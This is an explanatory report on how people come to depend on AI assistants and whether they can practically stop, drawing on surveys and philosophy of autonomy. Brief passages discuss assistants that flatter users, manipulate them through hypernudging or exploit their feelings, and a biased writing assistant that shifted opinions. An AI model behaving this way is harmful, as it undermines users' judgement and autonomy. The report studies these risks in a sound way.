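# Dependence on AI assistants and the practical ability to opt out

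## Reliance, dependence and what it takes to stop

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions or carries out tasks when a user asks. Today it usually has a large language model at its core, which is a program that learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Dependence on an assistant means reliance that a person could end only with great difficulty or loss. This may be because a skill has faded, because their judgement or confidence has weakened, or because there is no longer any other affordable way to get the task done. Researchers have not settled how often ordinary use leads to losses like these. Some studies find them, and some well-designed ones find none that last. Opting out here means refusing to use AI or giving it up, though people also use the phrase for the separate matter of keeping their data out of AI training.

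Suppose an analyst at an insurance company has used an AI assistant to draft every report on disputed claims for two years. She pastes in the file, asks for a draft, corrects it and sends it on. Then the company announces that using the tool is optional. Nobody will penalise her for working without it, so she tries writing the next report herself. It takes most of a day instead of an hour, and she is unsure which facts from the file to put first. Her manager, who is used to getting four reports a week, asks on Wednesday where they are, and by Friday she is using the assistant again.

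All week, the analyst had *formal exit*, meaning she was permitted to stop. She lacked *practical exit*, the ability to refuse or stop without consequences beyond what she could reasonably bear. Formal exit is mostly a yes-or-no matter that one can look up in a contract or policy, while practical exit comes in degrees and varies from person to person. One analyst might be barely affected by a day's delay, while another might lose her job over it.

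### The vocabulary

*Reliance* means using an assistant's output or action in place of one's own work on a task. The analyst relies on the tool whenever she sends a draft that uses its wording. The term does not imply blame, and people often benefit from relying on assistants. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 68 percent of the American employees who use AI for writing and editing say it has made them more productive.

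*Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong or unsuited to the task, as when the analyst lets a wrong accident date stand because the paragraph around it reads well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the term describes behaviour, not an attitude. Trust makes overreliance more likely, but so does a deadline, and a user who distrusts the assistant may still accept a bad draft to save an hour. The paper's examples include the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The opposite error, underreliance, wastes good work, as when the analyst throws out a sound draft because last month's contained a mistake.

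*Dependence* concerns what would happen if a person stopped using the assistant, so no single piece of their work can reveal it. An analyst who catches every error in the assistant's drafts but could not write one alone is dependent without being overreliant. A newcomer who accepts a false citation in his first week is overreliant, but he could easily give up the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar line between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning. They define overdependence by that substitution, whereas this report defines dependence by how hard it would be to stop, so someone who hands over a great deal of work but could easily take it all back does not count as dependent.

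*Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Writing a shopping list is one example, and so is asking an assistant to summarise a claims file instead of holding its details in memory. Offloading is much older than AI and often sensible. The worry is what happens to an ability that someone offloads for years.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when the analyst can no longer put a forty-page file in order by herself. A trainee who started work with the assistant and never learned to do this has a different problem, because he had no skill to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish narrow deskilling from broad. Someone who gets slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators has lost a small, well-defined skill to a very reliable tool. They argue that language models could weaken writing, reasoning and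 judgement together, which they consider worse because the models are not yet reliably correct across those areas and because people need those abilities for nearly everything else, including deciding what to believe. Improvements in the models weaken the first reason but not the second, at least for anyone who ever has to think without the assistant.

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without the assistant, such as how well the analyst writes a report with the tool switched off. Her assisted reports are a poor guide to it, because she could produce a good one with almost any level of skill. A researcher who wants to know how much skill she has kept therefore has to test her without the assistant.

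### Four conditions of practical exit

For the analyst's permission to be of use to her, four things have to hold:

1. She has the skill to do the task.
2. She has the judgement to notice when she should not follow the assistant.
3. She is willing to work without it.
4. She has an alternative that other people will accept, at a cost she can bear.

This taxonomy, which is not a standard one, organizes research that psychologists, philosophers, designers and lawyers have done for different purposes.

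Her own skill has to be good enough for whoever reads the reports, even if it doesn't match the assistant's. She can be out of practice when she stops, but it matters how much time and effort she would need to recover the skill, and how many errors she would make along the way. If she could get back to standard in three slow weeks, she can still opt out, though with some difficulty. If it would take a year, being allowed to stop using the assistant is of almost no use to her.

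Judgement is on the list because people seldom give up a tool entirely. An analyst decides report by report whether to use the assistant, and if she cannot see that a draft is wrong, she will not know that she should write that report herself. People also tend to check an automated system less when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. Judgement overlaps with skill, because spotting a weak argument draws on much of the knowledge needed to make a strong one, but a person can be better at one than the other. A retired editor may spot errors easily but write slowly, and a fluent writer may not check the assistant's drafts.

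Willingness is harder to assess. A person who could do the task may not want to, or may believe that she can't. If the analyst has thought it over and would rather spend her time interviewing claimants than drafting, her reluctance to go back to drafting seems no more a defect than a driver's reluctance to walk. If she avoids drafting because she has come to believe, wrongly, that she writes badly, she has lost confidence in an ability she still has. The two cases look much the same from outside, and a survey question about preferences would probably not distinguish them.

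Someone who has lost no skill may still be unable to stop using an assistant if there is no acceptable alternative. Even if the analyst had kept all her skill, she would still have been pushed back to the tool because her manager expected four reports a week. Outside work, the alternative may be getting the same service or decision from a person, which is no longer possible when an office closes its counter. Moving to another company's assistant does not count as an alternative here, but the switching cost, which is what a user loses by moving to another provider or to none, can still help to keep people where they are. For people who never took up an assistant, having an acceptable alternative is the condition that matters most, because their skills are as good as they ever were.

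All four conditions have to hold, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, practice will not change a manager's quota, and a legal right to refuse will not restore a lapsed skill. Reliance that a user can still end in practice is *reversible reliance*, and it can involve very heavy use.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and 4 percent said they used them almost constantly.

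The other half never used chatbots, mostly for reasons other than a lack of access or know-how. Six in ten of these non-users said a lack of interest was a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. But some of them still use AI in other ways. Six in ten of all adults surveyed said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so if half of adults never use a chatbot, at least one in ten must read AI summaries but never use a chatbot.

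Frequent use is growing quickly. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos in which the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. The March figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, a month earlier, that about a quarter used chatbots daily. Differences in wording and sampling may explain the gap. The rise within one series is more reliable evidence than the level in any single poll.

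Kemp's figures for the second quarter of 2026 show that 52 percent of American workers use AI in their jobs, 30 percent at least a few times a week and 15 percent daily. Writing and editing is the most common use, at 51 percent of those who use AI at all, followed by search and research at 49 percent. The analyst therefore uses AI for a common kind of task, but she probably uses it more intensively than most. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national tracker's estimates for May, when 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work but it accounted for only 6.3 percent of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use it on average for about 14 percent of their working time, or between five and six hours of a forty-hour week. A minority may use it for nearly everything, but the average is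 too low for the typical user to have handed over the job.

Most people who use AI assistants frequently report no change in mental effort, even though they spend less time searching and writing than before, according to Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. They could still be offloading a good deal of thinking, since they may spend the effort they save on one task on another, or on checking what the assistant produced. Their reports may also be inaccurate, because people may be poor judges of how hard they are thinking.

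Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42 percent of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work, and one in ten turns to them for emotional support. *From asking to doing* (2026), which uses OpenAI's own data, finds that the most common uses worldwide are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task; outside work, asking for information is the largest category. The data cover only individual accounts, so they leave out many of the accounts that employers run. The difference between asking and doing matters for opting out, because a person who has an assistant do a task gives up practice at it, while a person who asks what to do hands over some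 of the judgment.

Use also tends to increase with time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users six months after signing up were sending 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. The rise in daily messages is better evidence of increased use, but it could equally reflect growing dependence or people learning what the tool is good for.

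The work people hand over to assistants is also changing. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI widened access to "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and act before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Unlike the analyst, who knew which task she would have to take back, someone who gives up an assistant like this may have to take back things she didn't know it was watching for.

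These figures show how many people rely on assistants and how much. They don't measure dependence, because they don't show how hard it would be for any of those people to stop.

### Why the ability to stop might matter

One reason to care about how hard it is to stop is autonomy, which means making one's own decisions according to one's own values. Autonomy requires competence, which is the ability to understand a situation, make a plan and carry it out. It also requires authenticity, which means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. The analyst's competence suffers if she can no longer tell whether a report is sound. Her authenticity is in question if the assistant's drafts have influenced which claimants she thinks deserve belief, in a way she would reject if she knew about it. Philosophers disagree about what competence and authenticity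 require, and about whether losing the practical ability to stop is in itself a loss of autonomy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, adds a further element, agency, meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. It counts risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It cites early evidence that relying on such AI can weaken critical thinking and memory, and that people tend to accept its output too readily. It also reports mixed findings on companion chatbots. But it finds very few long-term studies, so it is hard to distinguish a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people think and decide.

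## When depending on an assistant reduces autonomy, and when it does not

An analyst who can no longer draft her own reports depends on her assistant. A man with failing sight who uses one to find his way around a city also depends on it, but he may have more control over his life than he had before. Most philosophers who write about assistants accept that dependence reduces autonomy in some cases and not in others, but they disagree about what makes the difference. It could be the skill a person loses, the way her values change, or the terms on which she depends on the tool and the company that provides it.

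Much of the recent argument concerns autonomy within a domain, a person's ability to govern her own decisions in one area of skill, such as assessing claims or diagnosing patients. She can lose some autonomy in one domain without losing any in others. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI support can damage both components of this autonomy, competence and authenticity.

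### The competence argument

Their case about competence rests on four premises:

1. To be autonomous in a domain, a person needs skilled judgement in it, and she needs to be able to tell whether her decisions are serving her own aims.
2. If she bases her decisions on a tool's output, she can tell this only if she can tell when the tool is likely to be wrong.
3. AI systems seldom give a usable sign that they are failing.
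4. Long reliance on such a system also weakens her own skill and her confidence in it.

If all four are true, someone who relies on AI in a domain has less autonomy there while she uses it, and loses more over time.

The requirement that the analyst can track her own decisions comes from work on metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Doubt makes her reread a paragraph. If she feels sure when she shouldn't, she carries on towards a decision she would reject if she saw it clearly. Because Buijsman and colleagues count metacognition as part of competence, they can say that a person has lost autonomy even when she still knows everything she used to.

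With most tools, people can notice a failure or are trained to handle it. A broken shovel looks broken and feels wrong in the hands. Radiologists learn how a scanner can fail, and they pause the scan when a patient stops holding their breath. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on. AI systems usually come with no comparable signs or training. Image recognisers have mistaken other bright yellow objects for bananas, and a tiny change to an input can make a system badly wrong while it reports high confidence. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* points out that people may also accept a written answer unchecked because it is fluent and coherent.

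This premise depends on the current state of technology, so it could stop being true. An assistant that expressed doubt when, and only when, it was likely to be wrong would supply the missing sign. In 2025 Buijsman and colleagues thought reliable estimates of uncertainty were still some way off. They also cited tests in which explanations of an AI system's output did not make users better at rejecting its mistakes. They were more hopeful about design patterns such as a warning when a case is unlike the data the system learned from.

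The evidence cited for fading skill is suggestive but uneven, and of the four premises, this one most needs better experiments. Financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI. Auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Students who had used AI prompts while reviewing each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were removed. But the finance result relies on self-reports, the audit study dates from 2014, and the student study did not cover long-term effects.

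The argument may also cover too many cases. Few people can tell when their surgeon or accountant is making a mistake, but it would be odd to say that hiring one makes them less self-governing. A defender could reply that people can rely on licences, second opinions and the threat of a lawsuit instead of checking the work themselves. That seems right, but then the analyst's problem may be that her assistant has no similar safeguards, and improving her own judgement would be only one way to solve it.

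Buijsman and colleagues do not think every lost skill matters. They say a coder who can no longer write as much code unaided may have lost nothing important if she does better with the assistant than she once did alone. People often give up some autonomy over a task to gain more over their larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about a loss of control over decisions and values.

Most jobs mix doing with deciding. A coder, for example, also decides how to store customers' passwords. If she can't tell whether the assistant's method is safe, she has lost control of that decision, even though she would call it coding. So the concession covers a coder who has stopped writing routine code but can still judge what she gets back. It is also based on comparing what she can do with the assistant to what she used to do without it, which doesn't show how well she would manage if she had to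 stop using it.

### What remains when the tool is gone

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, sorts tools for thinking by what people can do once the tools are gone. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he calls the abacus a complementary artifact because practice gives expert users a mental model they can calculate with, so they no longer need the beads. He says much the same of slide rules and maps. He calls a calculator or a satellite navigation system a competitive artifact because it makes people more capable only while they have it.

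Krakauer argues that an abacus leaves its users more able, and that people who lose a competitive tool, such as satellite navigation, "are no better than when we started". The second claim is weaker than saying that the tool leaves them less able. Someone who never learned to find her way and has followed a screen for ten years is as lost without it as she was at the start. The philosopher John Danaher, restating the distinction in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, adds "and possibly worse", which covers the taxi driver who once knew the streets and has since forgotten them. Only the driver has lost a skill, though neither of them could easily do without the screen.

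Krakauer puts machine-learning systems in the same class as the calculator. That seems hasty for a general-purpose assistant, because its class depends on how someone uses it. An analyst who writes her own draft and asks for criticism may develop better habits that she can use without the assistant. She probably won't if she asks it to write the draft. She could use it both ways in a single afternoon.

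Krakauer's deeper fear is about motivation. He thinks recommendation systems weaken people's willingness to explore options and exercise judgement, much as eating the lotus made the sailors in the *Odyssey* stop caring about home. A test of skill would not have detected the change in the sailors, who could presumably still row but no longer wanted to leave.

### When a change of values is not one's own

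Buijsman and colleagues make a parallel argument about authenticity. Some philosophers judge whether a person is authentic by whether she acts on motives she endorses at a single moment. A hiring manager committed to fairness who uses a biased filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six fails this test because her decision conflicts with a value she still holds. The test misses someone whose values have changed, because she may wholeheartedly endorse what she now does. One also has to ask how she came to endorse it.

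Philosophers have not agreed on what makes such a change authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a minimal condition, that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't compare it with her practical identity, their term for the central commitments that shape how someone sees the world and makes decisions. Suppose that after two years the analyst treats gaps in a claimant's memory as a sign of fraud. If she reached that view from the cases she handled and can state it, the change is her own, even if the view is wrong. If she absorbed it from the phrasing of the drafts and has no way of discovering this, the change is inauthentic.

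Buijsman and colleagues cite two experiments that make the worry more concrete. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from an assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. These participants were more likely than people without such help to argue the assistant's side, and to lean that way when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only about 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave volunteers a biased AI aid for classifying medical images, and the volunteers kept making more errors than an unaided group after the aid was gone. Neither study tested whether these effects lasted for months or built up with use, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they "postulate" the cumulative change.

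The condition itself also has a problem. The people in the writing experiment had not noticed the bias, but they could in principle have become aware of it, because someone could have told them. Counting their change of opinion as inauthentic would require a stricter condition, perhaps that a person would be likely to notice the bias in ordinary use. But few people notice themselves acquiring their parents' attitudes to money, and it would be strange to call all of those attitudes inauthentic. One could answer that children usually get a chance to question what they absorbed, or that parents are not trying to keep a customer. On either answer, awareness at the time matters less than the motives of whoever exerts the influence or the later chance to question it.

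Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values harder to repair than lost competence. Skills can return, sometimes as soon as the AI system is gone, but a person whose values have shifted judges the shift partly by her new values and may resist going back. This reasoning is persuasive. They also say that people can detect a loss of competence more easily than a change in values, for example by introspection. That claim is hard to reconcile with their other argument, which depends on people not noticing when their judgement is going wrong.

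### Danaher's framework

Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), is less alarmed than most critics. He was writing about tools such as Siri and Cortana, and only their use in private life, for choosing films, booking travel, filing taxes and sending messages. He starts by observing that a tool changes a task as well as taking over part of it. Someone who does sums on paper gets better answers, but she gets them by writing and reading digits instead of holding them in her head. So one has to look at everything the person now thinks about and does, which he calls her cognitive ecology, and not only at whether one ability fades.

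He applies this to the fear of mental degeneration, which he takes mainly from the writer Nicholas Carr. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had argued in 1911 that civilisation advances as people do more things without thinking, because this saves their attention for what matters. Carr replies that people never get this benefit, because a mind that stops working at things loses the ability to think deeply. Carr's evidence includes an experiment in which people who had worked on a puzzle without on-screen hints later solved it with fewer wrong moves, and remembered it better eight months afterwards.

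Danaher accepts that abilities fade and asks which ones are worth keeping. His bank's app tracks his spending, so he no longer keeps a running total in his head, and he saves more money than when he tried to keep one. He thinks this was a good trade because he was bad at budgeting and disliked it. But he advises people to cultivate an ability themselves if the activity is valuable in itself, as reading philosophy is for him, or if they are likely to be separated ("decoupled") from the tool. He also notes that people who are short of money or time have less attention to spare, and that an assistant might free up some of it.

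The value of keeping skills in reserve depends heavily on how likely decoupling is. Danaher thinks of decoupling mostly as breakdown or disconnection, which he considers rare enough that building up such a reserve may waste effort. But people can also be separated from a tool by a price rise, a withdrawn feature or their own decision to stop using it, even when the network is working. Danaher does mention leaving by choice, and concedes that the disadvantages could outweigh the benefits in a world organised around these tools.

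Danaher tests the worry about autonomy against three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must understand the reasons for her choice, have an adequate range of good options, and be free of coercion and manipulation. Danaher thinks people who use assistants usually still meet the first condition, because someone who follows a recommendation can understand why she deferred to it. Assistants may also improve her options by shortening an unmanageable list. He is more worried about manipulation, especially what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging, in which software keeps rearranging a user's choices in response to her past behavior. But he points out that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making, and that churches and states have long greatly influenced what people choose. He advises considering who built the assistant and why, and being most wary where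 the options were never overwhelming.

Danaher also warns against feeling helpless, since no law or moral duty forces anyone to use an assistant. That was fair for film recommendations in 2018, but it shows only that people are formally free to stop, and the analyst has that freedom too. Because Danaher set workplaces aside, her case doesn't refute him, but it limits how far his reassurance applies.

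Danaher disagrees with the philosopher Evan Selinger, who called apps that send affectionate messages on a schedule deceptive. Danaher argues that a man who sets up three sincere messages on Monday still means them when they arrive on Thursday. He takes more seriously Selinger's point that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment, which an app cannot do for the sender. He therefore recommends writing such messages oneself often enough to remain able to, and leaving texts such as "arrived safely" to the software. He also raises a puzzle that he does not fully resolve. People often say "I love you" back out of habit, and hardly anyone objects, so critics need to explain why that is better than having an app send the message.

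### If the assistant is part of the mind

All these arguments treat the person and the tool as separate. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that separation. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their best-known example. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes what he learns, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They rely on the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes and defends. Roughly, the principle is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

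Clark later applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, testing the analyst with her assistant switched off is like testing Otto without his notebook, because each test removes part of the person being tested. Nobody thinks Inga is less autonomous because she depends on her hippocampus. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* counts an outside resource as part of someone's cognitive system if it is reliably available and well integrated into how they work. If the analyst's assistant meets that condition, her competence is whatever the two can do together, and it has probably grown.

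This is a powerful reply because its defenders can accept the results of every experiment on fading skill and reject only the assumption that unaided performance was the right thing to measure. Whether it succeeds depends on how closely an assistant resembles the notebook, and the two differ in several ways.

One difference between Otto's notebook and an AI assistant is who controls it. Otto writes the entries himself, and they stay as he wrote them. The company that runs an assistant can alter it overnight, raise the price or shut it down. In early 2023 the company Luka removed some features of its Replika companions, and some users felt that they had lost their best friend. If such a tool is part of a person's mind, a company that alters it is altering her mind without asking her. A provider's power therefore looks more serious under the extended mind thesis than under the ordinary view.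 A model that someone runs on her own computer would largely avoid this problem, and it is a better candidate for being part of her mind.

Counting an assistant as part of its user's mind would not avoid the problem of undetected failure. Otto can trust his notebook because he knows how it can fail: he may have forgotten to write something down, or a page may be missing. Inga often feels uncertain when her memory is weak. An assistant's user may have neither that knowledge nor that feeling. Human memory can also be vivid and wrong, however, and no one concludes that Inga's memories are not hers. The comparison therefore depends on how often each fails without warning, which will differ from task to task.

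*The synthetic position* argues that a language model in conversation is an interlocutor, unlike the stores of information that earlier research on offloading considered. If so, the analyst's assistant is more like a colleague than a notebook, and people don't usually count their colleagues' knowledge as their own, however often they ask for it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the category of "midtended" cognition, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside equipment. This seems to describe co-writing with an assistant better than either of the older categories. It also suggests that competence in such work belongs only partly to the person, and that she keeps only that part when she stops using the assistant.

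### Moral skills and the surroundings that sustain them

There may be some abilities that no tool can exercise for a person. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that moral skills are as vulnerable to disuse as craft skills, and she calls their loss moral deskilling. Patience, honesty and noticing that someone is upset all take practice. Much of that practice comes from dealing with people who disagree, want something else or are having a bad day. An AI companion that always adapts to its user provides little of it. A weaver replaced by a loom can take up another trade, but it is hard to think of a life in which someone doesn't need to treat others well.

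Ferdman (2025) builds on this in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*. She thinks losing a skill like basket-weaving or coding may be harmless, and that people have always lost old skills as technology gave them time for new ones. But she thinks we should always worry about the decline of core human capacities: to know and reason, to form relationships and act morally, to create, and to exert one's will. She holds that developing and using these capacities is part of a flourishing life, a position she calls developmental perfectionism.

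Ferdman argues that willpower alone is not enough protection, because developing a capacity takes long practice, including failure, and usually other people who teach both how to do the thing and why it is worth doing. A person's surroundings also have to invite that practice, as a library invites reading. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they rarely invite practice and also discourage people from compensating elsewhere. If colleagues no longer value careful argument, for example, a newcomer has nobody to learn it from, and only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase Ferdman borrows, would learn it anyway.

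Ferdman's main example is an assistant that plans its user's day, and eventually her career or her search for a partner. Planning involves settling on one option and coordinating it with one's other aims and with other people. A user who accepts a finished plan does less of this. Ferdman says the user becomes a plan-follower instead of a plan-former, responding to prompts much as one acts from habit. This description doesn't quite fit Ferdman's own example, where the user starts the process by asking for help and then refines the plan. It fits assistants like OpenAI's dots better, because they act before anyone asks.

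Ferdman accepts using a planning assistant for a daily schedule or to talk through ideas, and she does not consider the user's surroundings hostile if the time saved goes into other demanding activities. She worries about a single assistant that replaces activity across most of life, leaving the user few other activities to compensate with. Whether people do compensate is an empirical question, and she describes some of the relevant evidence as tentative.

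Ferdman's conclusion is also about flourishing, which is different from autonomy. She holds that following an assistant's plan is worse than forming one's own, even when the plan is good and fully fits one's values. A person might understand this and still prefer to hand over the planning and spend her evenings with her children. On most accounts of autonomy, that choice is hers to make. The case for calling it a loss of autonomy is stronger if she never had surroundings in which she could have learned to plan, because then she did not give up the ability. The case is also stronger as a matter for public policy, and in a summary of a talk, Ferdman favours regulation against capacity-hostile AI environments.

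### Depending on good terms

Feminist philosophers developed the account known as relational autonomy, which starts from how much people rely on one another. It holds that a person becomes and stays self-governing through her relationships and social circumstances, which can support her or hold her back. Nobody is independent of parents, teachers and doctors, so dependence alone can't be a failure of autonomy. Whether it reduces a person's autonomy depends on how the other party treats her and what she can do about it. The idea helped to change medicine. In shared decision-making, the doctor brings medical knowledge, the patient brings her preferences and circumstances, and they decide together. The patient does not have to be able to treat herself. Relational autonomy also explains why the earlier example of relying on a surgeon seemed unobjectionable, even though the patient could not spot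 the surgeon's mistakes.

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling, Vallor and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google, ask what terms would make a relationship with an AI assistant acceptable. They take four values (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) from accounts of good human relationships and use them to set a minimum standard. An assistant falls short on benefit if it gives dangerous advice, and on flourishing if it flatters its user so steadily that she never has to reconsider anything.

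Manzini and colleagues connect autonomy with consent. Consent is valid only if a person is capable of giving it, has the relevant information and chooses voluntarily. Clicking "accept" on the first day is weak evidence of any of this when the tool is so general that nobody can foresee what a user will do with it. Emotional dependence can also make her later choices less free, because a user who finds it almost impossible to part with an assistant is easier to manipulate. They also point to an imbalance that most friendships don't have. An assistant can exploit the user's feelings but has none of its own for her to appeal to, so disappointment and anger, which people ordinarily use to hold each other to account, have no effect on it.

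Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant can't care about anyone, but argue that standards for human relationships can still apply because the relationship always includes a third party, the developer, who can take on responsibilities. Those responsibilities matter most in what they call material dependence, where leaving causes practical difficulties as well as pain. Their example is the man from the start of this section, who is visually impaired and doesn't sign up for a support programme because an assistant already helps him get around the city. As long as the assistant works, it is hard to see what autonomy he has lost. If the company withdraws it, he has neither the assistant nor the programme.

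Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers who let people become dependent in this way owe them something like the care that doctors and therapists owe their patients, though they do not say that the same professional rules apply. At the least, a company that ends a service should try to limit the harm to people who rely on it. A developer could fully meet that duty by keeping the service running, even if the man never became able to manage without it.

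## Whether autonomous reliance must be reversible

Suppose the company behind the visually impaired man's assistant keeps the service running for the rest of his life. If he is still fully autonomous, then autonomous reliance does not have to be reversible. Philosophers have argued over similar cases for centuries, mostly about people who sign away their freedom, but they have often answered two different questions. One is whether a person who can no longer stop is less autonomous. The other is whether anyone may prevent her from entering that position. The answers can differ, because a person may be entitled to make a choice that leaves her less autonomous.

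### Mill on giving up one's freedom

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not restrict an adult's conduct for the adult's own good. Yet he approved of the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because nobody can claim to be "free not to be free". Mill would leave people alone out of respect for their liberty, since what someone freely chooses is probably at least bearable to him, and he usually does best by pursuing his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty. Because he cannot leave, his staying is no longer evidence that the arrangement suits him.

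Mill thought these reasons applied far beyond slavery, though he accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to some limits. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw.

His point about evidence applies well to AI assistants. As long as the analyst could easily go back to drafting her own reports, her daily use of the tool is some evidence that it suits her. Once stopping would put her job at risk, she would use it every day whether it suited her or not. The more people depend on a product, the less its provider can infer from heavy use about how much they value it.

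The point about liberty applies less well. A slave loses control over nearly everything, while an analyst who has forgotten how to put a file in order can still change jobs, marry and vote. Mill thought ordinary people often had reason to do a job themselves even where officials would do it better, because it would exercise their judgement. That is close to an argument against handing everything to an assistant, but Mill called such matters "questions of development", not questions of liberty. By his classification, losing a skill would be a loss of liberty only if it left the analyst unable to run her own affairs.

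Mill supports the idea that formal permission is not enough. Objecting to taxes meant to discourage drinking, he wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who cannot pay it.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks part of Mill's argument against slavery contracts fails, because the would-be slave might be right that the bargain serves his interests. Dworkin would still refuse the contract, to preserve the man's ability to make choices later. He asks what restrictions rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own mistakes, and suggests they would want it for decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible. Irreversibility alone is not enough. Dworkin could predict that he would find chess hard to give up once he became good at it, but chess was not going to threaten his whole way of life.

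Forgetting how to draft a report seems closer to the chess case. Losing the ability to tell good advice from bad is more serious, since Dworkin is especially concerned about changes that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices. He also remarks that even heroin might not seriously disrupt people's plans if they could always get enough cheaply. If he is right, the harm from relying on an assistant will depend largely on whether it stays cheap and reliably available.

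### Raz's adequate range of options

Joseph Raz, whose conditions for autonomy Danaher used to assess AI assistants, held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. In his example, a man who has fallen into a pit has only trivial things left to decide, though nobody is coercing him. Bad luck alone can therefore take away a person's autonomy. Severe poverty can do the same if it leaves a person no choices beyond how to get through each day.

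Losing one skill rarely has this effect. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall quotes Raz's test, which holds that people have innate drives to move about, use their senses, imagine, feel affection and occupy their minds. An autonomous person must have options that let her exercise all these capacities throughout her life, and she must be able "to decline to develop any of them". The analyst passes easily, because she can interview claimants, learn the piano or argue with her friends, and letting her drafting skills lapse is itself one of the options she is supposed to have. She would fail only if assistants took over so much of her life that little was left to occupy her mind, which is close to what Ferdman fears.

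Wall thinks the test is too weak. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that rejects much modern technology, would pass it, although Wall does not think their way of life supports autonomy. He also thinks that what counts as adequate varies from person to person. He calls an option *vital* if someone needs it to continue the life she has chosen. A man who has organised his life around a family farm loses a vital option when the market drives such farms out of business, even if he could take many other jobs.

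Vital options are a better guide to which skills matter than Raz's list of drives, because they reflect what a person has built on a skill. Writing unaided may be vital to a novelist but unimportant to an analyst who would rather be interviewing. The idea also covers people who have never used an assistant, such as a translator who keeps her skill but can no longer earn a living from it because all her clients have switched to machines. Wall does not conclude that she has a right to clients. Her interest supports a claim on others only if it is weighty enough to justify the duties it would impose on them, and preserving some vital options may be too great a burden.

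### Binding oneself on purpose

If autonomy required every choice to be reversible, many ordinary choices would not count as autonomous, such as taking religious vows, having children or spending fifteen years training for one profession. Neither would Ulysses contracts, in which a person arranges in advance for others to overrule her later wishes. The name comes from the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. Dworkin thinks the sailors were right to refuse to untie him. Wall, who wants people to remain autonomous throughout their lives, agrees that binding commitments are an important way of living on one's own terms.

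Specialisation also closes off options. A surgeon who never learned to repair a car, or has forgotten how, has not obviously lost any autonomy. But she built another skill instead, and she can choose among many mechanics. An analyst who leaves her drafting to an AI assistant gains time, but she may not use it to build another skill, and only one assistant may work with her company's systems.

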